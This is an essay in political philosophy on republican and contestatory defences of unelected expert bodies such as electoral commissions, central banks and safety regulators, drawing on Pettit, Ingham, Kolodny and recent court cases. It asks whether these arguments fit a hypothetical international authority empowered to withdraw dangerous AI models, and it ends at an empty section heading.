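# Republican and contestatory democratic defenses of unelected expert bodies, and whether they fit an international AI authority

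## Unelected expert bodies and the democratic objection to them

An expert body is a public body that holds delegated power, recruits its members for their expertise, and is neither elected nor directed day to day by elected politicians. Examples include electoral commissions, central banks and safety regulators. These bodies pose a persistent problem for democratic theory because their decisions bind millions of people who never voted for the officials and cannot vote them out.

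One answer to that problem comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living exponent, Philip Pettit, understands freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he argued that democracies do well to depoliticize some decisions by moving them from elected politicians to bodies at arm's length from them, provided that people can challenge what those bodies do and get reasons for it. Other democratic theorists suspect that such arrangements mostly protect elites. The dispute now also applies to proposals for an international authority over advanced AI, which, if states ever create one, would be an expert body much further removed from voters than a national regulator is.

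### What expert bodies do

Political scientists usually call these bodies "non-majoritarian institutions". The standard definition, from Thatcher and Stone Sweet's *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (2002), is governmental entities that hold some specialised public authority of their own and are neither directly elected by the people nor directly managed by elected officials. This excludes ordinary ministries, where civil servants work under a minister's orders, but covers many other bodies. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* lists their tasks as printing money, deciding on licences, fines, subsidies and permits, and auditing other parts of government.

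Electoral commissions are the first example. In the United Kingdom, four boundary commissions draw the lines between constituencies. The Speaker of the House of Commons is their nominal chair, but no other member of the Commons may sit on them. For a long time their proposals needed Parliament's approval, which they did not always get, and the complete set of recommendations they delivered in September 2018 never took effect. The Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020 gave the decision to the commissions, which until then had in effect only given advice. According to Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, the minister must now submit a draft order giving effect to whatever the commissions recommend. The government must normally do this within four months of the reports reaching Parliament. Some members tried to keep Parliament's right of approval while the bill was going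 through, but the House of Commons Library records that the attempt failed twice.

A central bank sets interest rates, which affect people's mortgage payments and how easily firms can borrow. In the United States, the governors of the Federal Reserve serve fourteen-year terms, far longer than any president, and the president may remove one only "for cause", meaning for some failing and not for a disagreement over policy.

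The third kind is the safety regulator, and a recent case shows how much power it can have. After an incident on a JetBlue Airbus A320 flight on October 30, 2025, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and it asked airlines to update about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). On November 28, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a binding emergency directive. It grounded affected aircraft after November 29 until airlines had installed a sound flight-control computer, a requirement that EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) later retained. EASA consulted the public afterwards, when it put the directive that replaced the emergency one out for comment before adopting it (EASA 2026).

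An expert body has power, rather than just an advisory role, when people must comply with its decisions even if they disagree. An airline that thought Airbus was being too cautious could have considered its request and kept flying. Once EASA had issued its directive, the airline had to comply whatever it thought. An adviser may have enormous influence, and a government that ignores its scientific advisers may lose votes, but the government still makes the decision and takes the blame. With an expert body, elected politicians have given the decision away. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define delegation as a formal act of public law that transfers policymaking authority from elected institutions, or institutions managed by elected politicians, to a body that is neither.

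### The democratic objection

Mathews (2016), in *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law*, gives a compact account of why this troubles people. On the conventional view, public power in a democracy is legitimate only so far as one can trace it back to the people. Elections tie officeholders to the public, and for agency officials that tie is missing. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Power to bind people is legitimate in a democracy only if the people authorize it and control its use.
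2. Only elections supply that authorization and control, either directly or through the politicians whom people elect.
3. The officials who run expert bodies do not stand for election, and elected politicians do not direct them.
4. So the binding power of expert bodies is not legitimate in a democracy.

Mathews notes that the worry grows the more an agency makes real policy choices of its own instead of carrying out the legislature's. Agencies make many such choices. In the autumn of 2015, American federal agencies were preparing 2,244 rules, 149 of which would each have an effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The complaint dates back to at least 1937, when a committee appointed by President Franklin Roosevelt warned about a "headless fourth branch" of government.

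Expertise does not remove this objection, because expert bodies also have to weigh competing values. Whether radiation can corrupt a flight computer is a question for engineers rather than voters. But deciding whether to ground thousands of aircraft means weighing a small chance of catastrophe against a large and certain disruption, and engineering can't determine how much weight each deserves. Interest rates are a plainer case, since savers and borrowers want different things. In a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch argued more generally that making policy almost always involves tradeoffs between competing values, even when technical experts do it.

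That case is the most consequential recent statement of the objection. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, telling them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On June 29, 2026 the Court ruled for him six to three and overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on to create dozens of independent agencies.

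The ruling interprets the American constitution, which places executive power in one president, and most of the opinion is about what the founders meant by that. A country with a different constitution need not follow it. But the historical discussion also contains a democratic argument. Chief Justice John Roberts took from James Madison the picture of a chain in which junior officials depend on senior ones, senior ones on the president, and the president on the community. The power to dismiss officials maintains that dependence. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire." An official whom the president cannot fire is outside the chain. This is a strict form of premise 2, in which control runs through a single elected person.

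The Court did not extend this argument to the Federal Reserve. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had also tried to remove, stay in her post while her lawsuit continues (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* reports that the Court held, by five votes to four, that governors may keep their protection from removal and are entitled to notice and a hearing before a removal takes effect. In *Slaughter*, Roberts had set the central bank apart because it may follow in the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. That distinction may be good constitutional history, but it is hard to defend as democratic theory. If voters can control officials only through the president's power to fire them,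 they have no more control over the people who set interest rates than over the people who police false advertising, and arguably more reason to want it.

### Where the replies differ

Some defenders of expert bodies accept premise 2 and dispute premise 3. They say that elected legislators wrote the statute that created the body, and that elected politicians choose its leaders and set its budget. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued similarly in her dissent in *Slaughter*. She wrote that nobody could seriously doubt that the trade commission's priorities had shifted across the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, even though its members were protected from dismissal.

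This defence has some force, though it works best on the first half of premise 1. An elected parliament can authorize a central bank by passing a law, but controlling what the bank then does is harder. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define a body's "zone of discretion" as the powers politicians have delegated to it, minus the instruments they keep for shaping or annulling its decisions. Politicians can shrink this zone whenever they like, but doing so also reduces the benefits of delegating. A central bank that had to clear each rate change with the finance minister would be under close electoral control but would have no real independence. The defence through premise 3 is therefore weakest for the bodies whose independence matters most.

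The republican reply disputes premise 2, specifically the word "only". Pettit makes this reply in his keynote address in Beazley, Pond and colleagues (2025), *2024 Royal Society of New South Wales and Learned Academies Forum*. He describes electoral commissions, central banks and statistics bureaus as "domain-specific authorities", each with power over one area, whereas a legislature or an executive has power over many. Asked about the complaint that unelected judges are undemocratic, he answered that it depends on treating electoral competition as the sole source of legitimacy and popular control. He thinks elections are indispensable, but that people also control those who govern them through courts, protest, public inquiries and officials' duty to explain themselves, and that these channels can reach unelected officials. If he is right, the conclusion does not follow, because the people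 could still control a body that lacks the electoral tie.

In the 2004 paper Pettit grants that if democracy means that the people as a whole impose their collective will, then handing decisions to unelected boards does compromise it. His case depends on a different idea of democracy, in which government should follow public reasons, the considerations that members of a community commonly accept as relevant to deciding public policy. He supports this idea there with only two short remarks, that common valuations are less mysterious than a collective will and that there is something attractive in having them rule. The keynote adds that different voting rules or constituency boundaries would produce a different "will of the people" from the same people. This is a fair objection to treating an election result as the people's voice, but it has less force against valuing elections simply because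 voters can use them to remove officials, which is mostly how the Court argues in *Slaughter*.

Two other defences of expert bodies are often confused with the republican one. The first holds that experts should decide because they know more and will decide better. The second holds that delegation makes promises credible, as when a government hands interest rates to a central bank so that lenders will believe its promise of low inflation. Either may be true of a body that the public has no way to challenge, so a republican defence cannot rest on either. Woodrow Wilson, a scholar of administration before he became president, held a strong form of the first view. Gorsuch recounts that Wilson compared letting the public near the new bureaucracy to letting a rustic handle delicate machinery.

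### An imagined case

It will help to have one hard case in view throughout. What follows is imagined.

In a hypothetical case, many states have signed a treaty creating an authority that can order dangerous advanced AI systems off the market. The authority orders the immediate withdrawal of a model used all over the world, because its staff have evidence that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. They will not publish the evidence, since describing what the model can do and which questions brought it out would also help such a person.

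Four parties object:

- The developer believes the finding is mistaken, or that a change to the model would remove the danger. It has good lawyers and engineers, and cannot test a finding that it has not seen.
- The state that hosts the developer helped to write the treaty. It now finds its largest technology company under orders from officials whom its own voters cannot remove.
- A second state has no AI industry. It signed the treaty with little say over the terms, and it doubts that anyone at the authority counted what its people would lose.
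- A hospital in that second state relies on the model to read scans, on wards that are short of specialists. It learns of the order when the model stops working.

Nothing like this could happen today, because the international bodies that deal with AI, including a United Nations scientific panel, advise governments and cannot command anyone. Proposals for stronger bodies, including treaty bodies with enforcement powers, are under debate.

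The imagined order is urgent, binding and technical, like EASA's, but in EASA's case the airlines knew what was wrong with their aircraft, and the public later had a chance to comment. The authority's link to voters is also much weaker. A patient at the hospital votes for a parliament, which supports a government, which has one voice among many in choosing the people who run the authority. Madison's chain at least ended in a president whom one electorate could replace, and this one does not. If elections are the only form of control that counts, the patient has almost no control over the authority.

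## What freedom as non-domination requires of those who govern

Whether anything besides elections can count as control depends on what the control is for. For Pettit, it protects people from domination. The Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will, and modern republicans have developed it into a definition that applies to slaveholders and also to governments, and therefore to central banks and safety regulators.

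### Domination without interference

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination in terms of interference. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a choice if it has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, even if it never does. Someone is an unfree person when another agent has this power over their basic liberties, which are the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking their minds, moving house or entering contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

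Older republican texts used the word "arbitrary" for this kind of power, which readers may take to mean power used badly. Roussin, in *La république au secours de la démocratie*, a review of Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012), notes that Pettit replaces the word with "uncontrolled" in the book. The change helps because two people can agree that nobody can check an official even if they disagree about whether the official has done well.

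The main rival definition comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. He pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* replies that there may be a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. A slave with a kindly master is in that position. If the master lets him do as he likes for his whole life, he loses no freedom in those choices on Berlin's definition. On the republican definition he is unfree throughout, because everything he does depends on the master's continued kindness.

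The two definitions also have different implications for government. Berlin saw no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule, since a benevolent despot might leave people alone. Republicans hold that the despot's subjects are unfree however well he behaves, and that people under a regulator nobody can check are unfree too, even if its judgement is superb.

Non-domination also differs from self-rule, the idea that people are free when they take part in making the laws they obey. A member of a small religious minority might belong to an assembly of all the citizens that decides everything by majority vote. She takes part on the same terms as everyone else, but the majority can still do what it likes to her. Rousseau thought that under the right conditions an outvoted citizen should conclude that she had been mistaken about the general will, which was her own will too.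 Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, finds it hard to see why she should regard the majority's will as hers, especially when she has good reason to suspect faction.

So he values political participation as an indispensable means to non-domination, not as freedom itself. This allows for expert bodies. If freedom consisted in deciding things together, people would lose some of it whenever a legislature handed a decision to a central bank. On the republican view, they lose freedom only if they can no longer control the bank.

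### Interference without domination

The definition also allows for interference that dominates nobody. Pettit's example is a person who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad and gives a friend their passport, with instructions to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday the traveller wants to fly, and the friend refuses to hand it over. The friend is interfering, but on the traveller's own terms, so the refusal does not subject the traveller to someone else's will. A state could in principle tax and punish people without dominating them, if it too interfered on their terms.

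The comparison is imperfect because the traveller chose the arrangement, whereas nobody chooses to be born under a state. Pettit develops much of his theory in addressing this difference. He replies that no agent imposed the system of states on anyone, and that nobody could now undo it. This reply does not apply to a central bank, which a legislature created on purpose and could abolish. The public therefore needs control over the bank's existence as well as its conduct.

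The friend answers to one traveller, but a state governs millions of people. Any citizen who demanded special control over it would be seeking power over the rest, so each can claim only an equal share of control. Millions of people will also never agree on terms as the two friends did. Pettit instead settles for terms that emerge from a system of influence open equally to everyone, and that everyone willing to live on equal terms with others is ready to accept.

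Initial consent would not be an adequate substitute. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might agree to become a slave in return for being taken to live in the city, but he would still have a master.

### The conditions on control

In *Democratic influence*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) sets conditions that popular control must meet if the state is not to dominate anyone. Citizens must share this control equally, and it must be "unconditioned" and "efficacious".

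Citizens need more than equal votes to share control of government equally, because the side that wins an election shapes policy for the whole term. As Roussin explains, members of the losing side therefore need other ways to contest decisions, such as courts and ombudsmen.

Control is unconditioned when it does not depend on the government's willingness to put up with it. Elections alone cannot secure this, since a government might cancel or rig them. Pettit also relies on dividing power among bodies that are unlikely to combine against the public, and on citizens who are disposed to watch the government and resist it. Groups that specialise in a field, such as prison conditions or the environment, watch it on other people's behalf, so he does not expect everyone to watch everything.

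Good officials are not enough to prevent domination, as a thought experiment in the 2019 chapter shows. A committee rules a country and always decides on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. Pettit holds that it still dominates the citizens, because nothing forces it to decide that way. It stops dominating them as other people gain the means to make it hard for the committee to decide in any other way. An expert body with able staff and excellent reasons is in the same position until somebody outside can hold it to those reasons.

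Any workable system gives officials some discretion, so Pettit needs a threshold for how effective the control has to be. He calls it the tough-luck test. Suppose the state decides to build a prison behind someone's house. The system passes if the householder has good reason to think it was just bad luck that the decision went against them, and not necessarily the work of a hostile or indifferent will. The test applies to the system, not to the householder's feelings, since a person may blame officials wrongly. In Pettit's 2026 statement of the test, the system can pass even if some official did want to hurt the neighbourhood, as long as the proper procedure would have put the prison there anyway.

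This last provision makes the test hard for the losing side to apply. The householder has to judge how the decision would have gone without the malice, which requires knowing which other sites the officials considered and why they rejected them. The hospital in the imagined case has far less information. It could attribute the withdrawal of its model to bad luck if it had reason to think that the authority would have acted just as quickly had the hospitals of powerful states depended on the model, but it cannot infer that from a screen that has stopped working.

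Officials might also tell the same people every time that they were unlucky. Pettit guards against this by requiring the system to be equally responsive to every group, so a long run of losses for one group would at least be evidence that the system fails.

Citizens do not need to intervene constantly to control those who govern. Pettit (2024), in *RSNSW Forum 2024 Philip Pettit keynote handout*, says that people may control government actively or on standby. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has standby control. In a good lesson the instructor never touches the pedal, but the car stays within limits the instructor sets, because the instructor would brake if it strayed. The public can hold the same kind of power over its officials. A parliament that has not overruled its central bank for twenty years may still control it in this sense.

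Standby control over an expert body is real only if somebody would notice the body straying, has the power to stop it, and would use that power. Twenty quiet years don't show that a central bank is under such control, because a bank that was out of control but happened to behave well would have the same record. Occasions on which a body did stray and somebody stopped it are much better evidence.

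### Ingham's theorem

Pettit's conditions refer to a direction that everyone is ready to accept. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, argues that the model of democracy in *On the People's Terms* does not produce one. In that model, people may argue for policies only with considerations that everyone regards as relevant. These arguments gradually build up a set of norms that everyone accepts, and the government may not adopt a policy that breaks any of them. But a policy can respect all of these shared norms and still break norms that only some people accept. It can even be unacceptable to every citizen, each for a different reason.

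Ingham then asks how a government under this kind of control would respond when citizens change their minds. He represents a norm as a set, containing the options that the norm permits. Each citizen accepts some collection of norms, and finds an option acceptable if all of those norms permit it. He assumes that every citizen finds at least one option acceptable. A function links the norms that all the citizens accept to the option that the government chooses, and he considers two requirements on it:

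- **Norm-based popular control:** if every citizen accepts a norm, the government chooses an option that the norm permits.
- **Positive responsiveness:** the government switches from x to y only if some citizen has come to recognise a reason for y over x, or has ceased to recognise a reason for x over y. A citizen recognises a reason for y over x by accepting a norm that permits y and rules out x.

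By the theorem, when there are three or more options, a government can meet both requirements only if one citizen is a dictator, meaning that the government's choice always satisfies every norm this citizen accepts, whatever anyone else thinks. Ingham derives this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. Under that theorem, if at least three outcomes can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, then one voter always decides the outcome.

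So unless one citizen is decisive, control of Pettit's kind will sometimes respond perversely. Ingham's example of this has two citizens, and it works just as well with a third who agrees with the first. Call them Ada, Ben and Cleo. The government has three options, and four norms are in play:

| Norm | Options it permits |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | x, y, z |
| Fair equality of opportunity | x, y |
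| Meritocracy | y |
| Difference principle (inequalities must benefit the worst off) | x |

At first all three citizens accept efficiency and fair equality of opportunity, and Ben also accepts meritocracy. The norms they share permit only x and y. The government likes z best, then x, then y, so it chooses x. Ben finds x unacceptable because it is not meritocratic.

Now Ben drops meritocracy and fair equality of opportunity and adopts the difference principle, so he accepts only x, the government's current policy. But efficiency is the only norm that all three citizens still share, and it permits every option. Ben's change of mind causes the government to move from x to z, even though all three citizens now accept x and none accepts z.

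Ingham does not think this refutes Pettit, but a defender has to give something up. Ingham considers positive responsiveness the least compelling requirement, though anyone who drops it must either accept cases like Ben's or find a subtler rule that excludes them. Keeping it and accepting a dictator would mean giving up equality, which the theory was meant to secure. The defender might also say that popular control depends on more than which norms people accept, for instance on how strongly they prefer one policy to another. Adding richer information of this sort is a well-known way to avoid impossibility results.

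The theorem also covers every combination of norms that citizens might hold. Pettit expects public argument to bring people's norms closer together, and if it does, some of the combinations the proof needs may never occur. But this convergence is a hope about how people argue and isn't logically guaranteed.

For expert bodies, the gap Ingham found before doing any mathematics matters more than the theorem. Pettit more or less concedes the gap in the 2019 chapter, where he calls decisions acceptable to all "under the abstract guise" of resting on considerations that all find relevant. A regulator can meet that standard and still do something that everyone subject to its decisions would reject. Shared reasons rule out some decisions but leave the regulator to choose among the rest, and in Ben's case the harm came from the government's preference among those remaining options.

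### Domination or inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republicans misdescribe what is objectionable about slavery and caste. He thinks the problem is subordination, meaning that one person stands below another in a hierarchy. Subordination is worst when the hierarchy is lasting, covers most of life and is hard to escape. He holds that only individuals can subordinate one another, because ranking a person below an organisation would be a kind of category mistake. Citizens can therefore be subordinated to officials, though not to the state itself. Officials avoid subordinating citizens by meeting conditions such as using their power only for impersonal reasons, living under their own rules, answering to citizens for what they do, and giving citizens an equal opportunity to influence them.

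If Kolodny is right, expert bodies may be easier to defend than republicans suppose. He leaves open whether equal influence is necessary when the other conditions hold. If it is not, a regulator that served impersonal reasons and was accountable for its conduct might wrong nobody, even if voters had little say over it.

Kolodny also thinks that nobody could enjoy non-domination. Any individual's neighbours could band together against them, so if the bare possibility of interference is enough for domination, countless possible gangs dominate everyone. Popular control of the state would not help, because a people strong enough to check the state could turn it against any individual by lifting the check.

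In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers the point about gangs by separating two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* a master to interfere with a slave, because the master exists and has the power now. It is merely possible *that* the neighbours might form a gang, and this is worth worrying about only to the extent that it is likely. He needs a different reply for the people who check a state, because they are already acting together. He describes them as a team that has a few ready-made plans, such as voting and going to court, but cannot devise new ones at will. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

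The reply works better for lawsuits than for elections. A majority can vote for a party that promises to target an unpopular minority, and that promise looks very much like a ready-made plan for doing so. Pettit's constitutional limits on singling people out might stop the party after it won, but then the minority's safety depends on those limits rather than on the people being a team.

Pettit is more convincing on whether inferiority is the real complaint. He uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her by law and custom. On Kolodny's account, power becomes subordination when the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or when the weaker party submits to it. As Pettit reads this, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted the power the law gave him. A republican would say that she still depends on his goodwill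 lasting, and would want to change the law.

Pettit accepts that both ideals are attractive, and that slavery and caste are wrong in too many ways to show which ideal is better. But he presses the same point about officials, finding it unclear whether Kolodny's conditions must bind them from outside or whether officials need only choose to meet them. If choosing is enough, then subjects have no complaint against the committee that always reasons well, even though nobody can stop it.

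## The case for taking some decisions away from elected politicians

If people are free only when they can control those who govern them, it might seem safest to leave every decision with politicians, whom voters can at least dismiss. An expert body is one more power for the public to keep in check. Pettit therefore needs a positive reason for creating such bodies, and he gives one in *Depoliticizing Democracy*. In steps, the argument runs:

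1. A democratic government should decide by deliberating about what is best for the community as a whole.
2. Voters cannot do this through referendums, so they must choose representatives.
3. Representatives want to win re-election, and on some questions this pulls their decisions away from the common good.
4. On those questions, a body at arm's length from politicians, with a suitable brief, would serve the common good more reliably.
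5. So a government that takes deliberation seriously has to depoliticize those questions.
6. The purpose of democracy is to make public reasons rule, and not to carry out a collective will.
7. So depoliticizing those questions is consistent with democracy, provided that people can contest the results.

Someone who cared only about good government could accept the argument up to and including step 5. Only step 6 makes it a defence of expert bodies as democratic.

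The paper takes step 2 for granted, but Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, had argued for it three years earlier. He imagines a party with three voting members, who settle each question by majority:

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Voter B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
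| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each voter is consistent. A would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes to pay for more of both. Yet there is a majority for more defence spending, a majority for more of the other spending, and a majority against new taxes, which is an impossible combination unless the government borrows. A party or a parliament is small and organised enough to notice the problem and vote again, but an electorate of millions is not. This is a good argument for having a parliament, but it does not by itself justify having a central bank.

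### Four ways that elections distort decisions

Politicians who draw constituency boundaries are judging their own case, because the lines help determine whether they keep their seats. Pettit thinks the rule against judging one's own case should bind politicians as much as judges. Many countries have given the job of drawing boundaries to electoral commissions, which must justify their decisions by strict guidelines that all sides of politics have had to accept. Pettit treats central banks the same way, because governments may be tempted to set interest rates with an election in mind.

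Pettit's more novel proposal concerns marginal seats, which either side could win. A government that can build a hospital in only one of two towns has a strong motive to choose the one where voters might switch sides. Pettit suggests that public spending above a certain amount should need a commission's approval whenever it benefits seats that are marginal to a stated degree. He leaves open who would sit on the commission. Its job would be much harder than drawing boundaries, which can follow a rule such as giving each constituency about the same number of voters. No comparable rule settles which town needs a hospital more, so the commission would in effect be making ordinary policy.

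Popular passion distorts decisions about crime. Pettit imagines a country where community service works well as the punishment for most offenders. Sooner or later, someone given a light sentence will commit a horrific crime that prison would have prevented. An opposition politician can then demand harsher sentences, sure of support from newspapers and television, and rivals are afraid to look soft on crime. The country may end up with more prisoners, higher costs and more crime.

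Pettit's real example is the American presidential election of 1988. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, had kept sentences there lighter than was common elsewhere, and the state's crime figures compared well with the national ones. His opponent, George Bush, drew attention to Willie Horton, a Massachusetts prisoner who had committed a terrible crime while on temporary release, and Dukakis arguably lost the initiative. Pettit would have parliament appoint a commission representing the relevant experts, different bodies of opinion and the people as a whole. It would set sentencing guidelines and judge any change by its total costs and benefits to the community.

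Moral ideals can have a similar effect without any anger. Suppose a country licenses brothels and bans soliciting on the street, and this protects prostitutes from abuse and disease better than prohibition would. Most voters still think prostitution is wrong. When a politician asks whether they accept it, they take this as a question about their own moral stand rather than about which system does less harm, and they answer no. Pettit thought addictive drugs were the best current example. He proposed a forum of professionals and people from different sectors of opinion to offer guidelines on what to legalise and how to regulate it.

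Sectional interest prevails when a project helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, as a new road, prison or airport often does. The few have more reason to organise, so politicians hear mostly from them. For such cases, Pettit proposes a deliberative poll, in which about three hundred randomly chosen citizens study a question before giving their opinions.

These remedies transfer different amounts of power. An electoral commission makes decisions itself, and the spending commission would hold a veto. The sentencing commission would set guidelines, but the forum on morals could only offer guidelines. The government would learn from the deliberative poll what informed citizens think, and the poll's participants would not be experts. So even if all four distortions are real, they support handing decisions to expert bodies in fewer areas than the slogan of depoliticizing democracy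 suggests.

### Public reasons and two kinds of error

Pettit thinks the public reasons of step 6 emerge as people argue about policy over time and come to expect one another to treat the same considerations as relevant. Some are neutral, such as the country's prosperity or the assurance that nobody enjoys special privileges. Others are complaints from a particular group that the rest can recognise as reasonable, for instance that a measure would make life hard for people in rural areas. Neither a benefit to one's own side nor an ideal that some citizens reject counts as a public reason.

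People who accept the same considerations often weigh them differently, and Pettit concedes that this may happen in most cases. The shared considerations may then support a procedure for settling the matter, such as a vote among representatives, referral to an impartial committee, or drawing lots. The whole argument depends on this point. If democracy means the rule of public reasons, committees and votes are both procedures for serving those reasons, and a country may use whichever does so better on a given question.

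Public reasons permit either politicians or an expert body to decide, so the case for an expert body on any particular question still depends on showing that politicians would do worse.

Pettit later tied this idea of democracy to non-domination in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards* (2019). He argues that a state can make laws without dominating people if those people force it to keep to standards they share.

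A government meant to act on public reasons may miss a policy that those reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that they don't support, a false positive. Elections mainly guard against false negatives, because parties competing for votes have a motive to look for proposals that people will like, at least where money and lobbying don't distort the competition. Elections are less effective at stopping false positives that serve a faction, which may be a majority voting for its own interests or insiders working theirs into policy out of public view. Pettit relies on contestation to catch such policies and on arm's-length bodies to prevent many of them.

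Moving a decision to an arm's-length body can reduce the risk of adopting bad policies but increase the risk of missing good ones, because a body outside electoral competition has no rival trying to replace it by offering a better idea. A sentencing commission, for example, might keep out vengeful policies but also go for decades without noticing a reform that public reasons support.

### What stays with parliament

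In Pettit's account, parliament keeps ultimate control over each of these bodies, and he does not claim that experts should govern. He describes parliament's control as "hands-off", meaning that it sets the body up but does not direct its decisions.

Each body also has a brief. *Freedom and political form* (Axtmann, 2019) recounts Pettit's later argument that appointed officials can be "indicative" representatives if their briefs are tight enough, because their decisions then indicate what people would decide for themselves if they had the same information. This is plausible for a boundary commission whose guidelines all the parties have accepted. But on sentencing, some citizens care most about deterrence and others about giving criminals what they deserve, so no single decision could indicate what all of them would choose.

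Giving parliament ultimate control also creates a dilemma. If parliament can easily overrule a sentencing commission, the next horrific crime will set off a campaign to do so, and politicians will be as frightened of looking soft on crime as they were before. If overruling it is nearly impossible, parliament has control in name only. The most promising arrangement probably lets parliament overrule the commission, but only openly and slowly enough for anger to subside.

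### Seidenfeld's case for the bureaucracy

The American legal scholar Seidenfeld had already made a bolder argument in *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992), and Pettit acknowledges it as broadly in the spirit of his own. Seidenfeld begins by rejecting three older justifications for letting agencies make policy.

One justification for delegating to agencies was that they merely carry out Congress's instructions. But Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to keep toxic substances in workplaces at the lowest feasible levels, and the agency, facing great expense for small gains in health, declined to begin setting standards for many of them. If an agency has this much room under a clear instruction, it has far more under a vague one. Another justification appealed to expertise, though most agency decisions do not follow from uncontroversial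 expert findings. The last was that interest groups strike efficient bargains through agencies. Seidenfeld argues that none of these explains why Congress should delegate questions that call for neither technical knowledge nor bargaining.

Seidenfeld's own justification is that agencies offer the best hope of government by deliberation that considers the values of the whole society. Their officials have more expertise than legislators and face less immediate political pressure. He would give them broad power to set policy, with Congress, the president and the courts reviewing what they do. Cass Sunstein, another civic republican, instead holds that Congress should make the basic value judgments. Seidenfeld also wants agencies to involve the public early in forming policy, members of Congress and White House staff to disclose all their dealings with agencies, and courts to ask whether an agency's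 policy choices are persuasive.

Pettit identifies questions on which electoral incentives mislead politicians and assigns each to a body with its own brief. Seidenfeld has agencies ordinarily make policy and elected politicians review it. His plan is harder to defend because reviewers need a standard, and an agency's statute may be too vague to provide one. Anyone can check a boundary commission's map against agreed guidelines, but the American broadcasting statute required the regulator to act according to the public convenience, interest or necessity, a standard almost any decision could meet.

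### Passion, expert habit and the long term

Pettit's sentencing example assumes that the lenient system works well and that the public is wrong to be angry about it, so passion is bound to look like the worse guide. But anger is sometimes the first sign that a system is failing people whom officials rarely meet. On Pettit's own account, a complaint that light sentences make poor districts less safe could count as a public reason, even if people make it angrily.

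Experts share similar training, tend to keep measuring what they have always measured, and may defend a policy because their profession built it. Central bankers and regulators can also have interests of their own. Pettit compares actual politicians with an ideal commission, and gives no evidence of how sentencing commissions have performed.

Axtmann thinks that Pettit inherited this distrust of the crowd. Cicero complained of the "licentiousness" of the Athenian masses, Milton excluded "the rabble" from the people, and delegates to the American constitutional convention spoke of "an excess of democracy". Pettit could still be right, because a claim can be true even if oligarchs have found it useful. But this history is a good reason to ask for evidence on each subject before accepting that public feeling about it is dangerous.

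Excluding moral ideals that some people reject raises another difficulty. Laws against cruelty to animals owe a lot to ideals that were once controversial, and animals cannot complain for themselves. The two sides of the prostitution debate disagree partly about whether the law should aim at the best overall consequences or express a moral judgment, so a forum that considers only costs and benefits favors one side from the start.

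Defenders of expert bodies often add that politicians cannot plan beyond the next election. Short-termism is not one of the four distortions, although the 2004 paper mentions that a depoliticized forum could take a long view. According to *Political Parties and Republican Democracy*, Pettit relies on short-termism in *On the People's Terms* as a reason to keep areas such as energy, the environment and fiscal policy at arm's length from politicians. Some short-termism is electoral interest, as when ministers put off a cost until after polling day. But Spitz (2023), in *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy*, recounts an example from the political scientist Giandomenico Majone that shows it can also arise without any of Pettit's distortions.

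A government introduces strict pollution controls with the support of most voters. A year later, a severe depression makes unemployment seem far more urgent than the environment. With an election coming, the government asks parliament to weaken the controls, or it delays them and cuts enforcement budgets. Polluters conclude that they can break the rules, and the policy fails. The problem is worse when success depends on several countries acting together, because each has to believe that the others' future governments will keep their promises.

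Short-termism doesn't require anyone to be vengeful, moralistic or selfish. Jobs are as much a public reason as clean air, and voters who change their priorities in a slump may be reasonable. Majone objects that nobody can rely on the policy lasting. He proposes an independent body, which loses credibility to the extent that elected politicians can challenge its decisions. This conflicts with Pettit's assurance that parliament keeps ultimate control. To cover short-termism, Pettit's argument would need the extra premise that today's majority is allowed to bind later ones, which is much harder to reconcile with democracy than a rule against politicians drawing their own electoral boundaries.

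### Who chooses the questions

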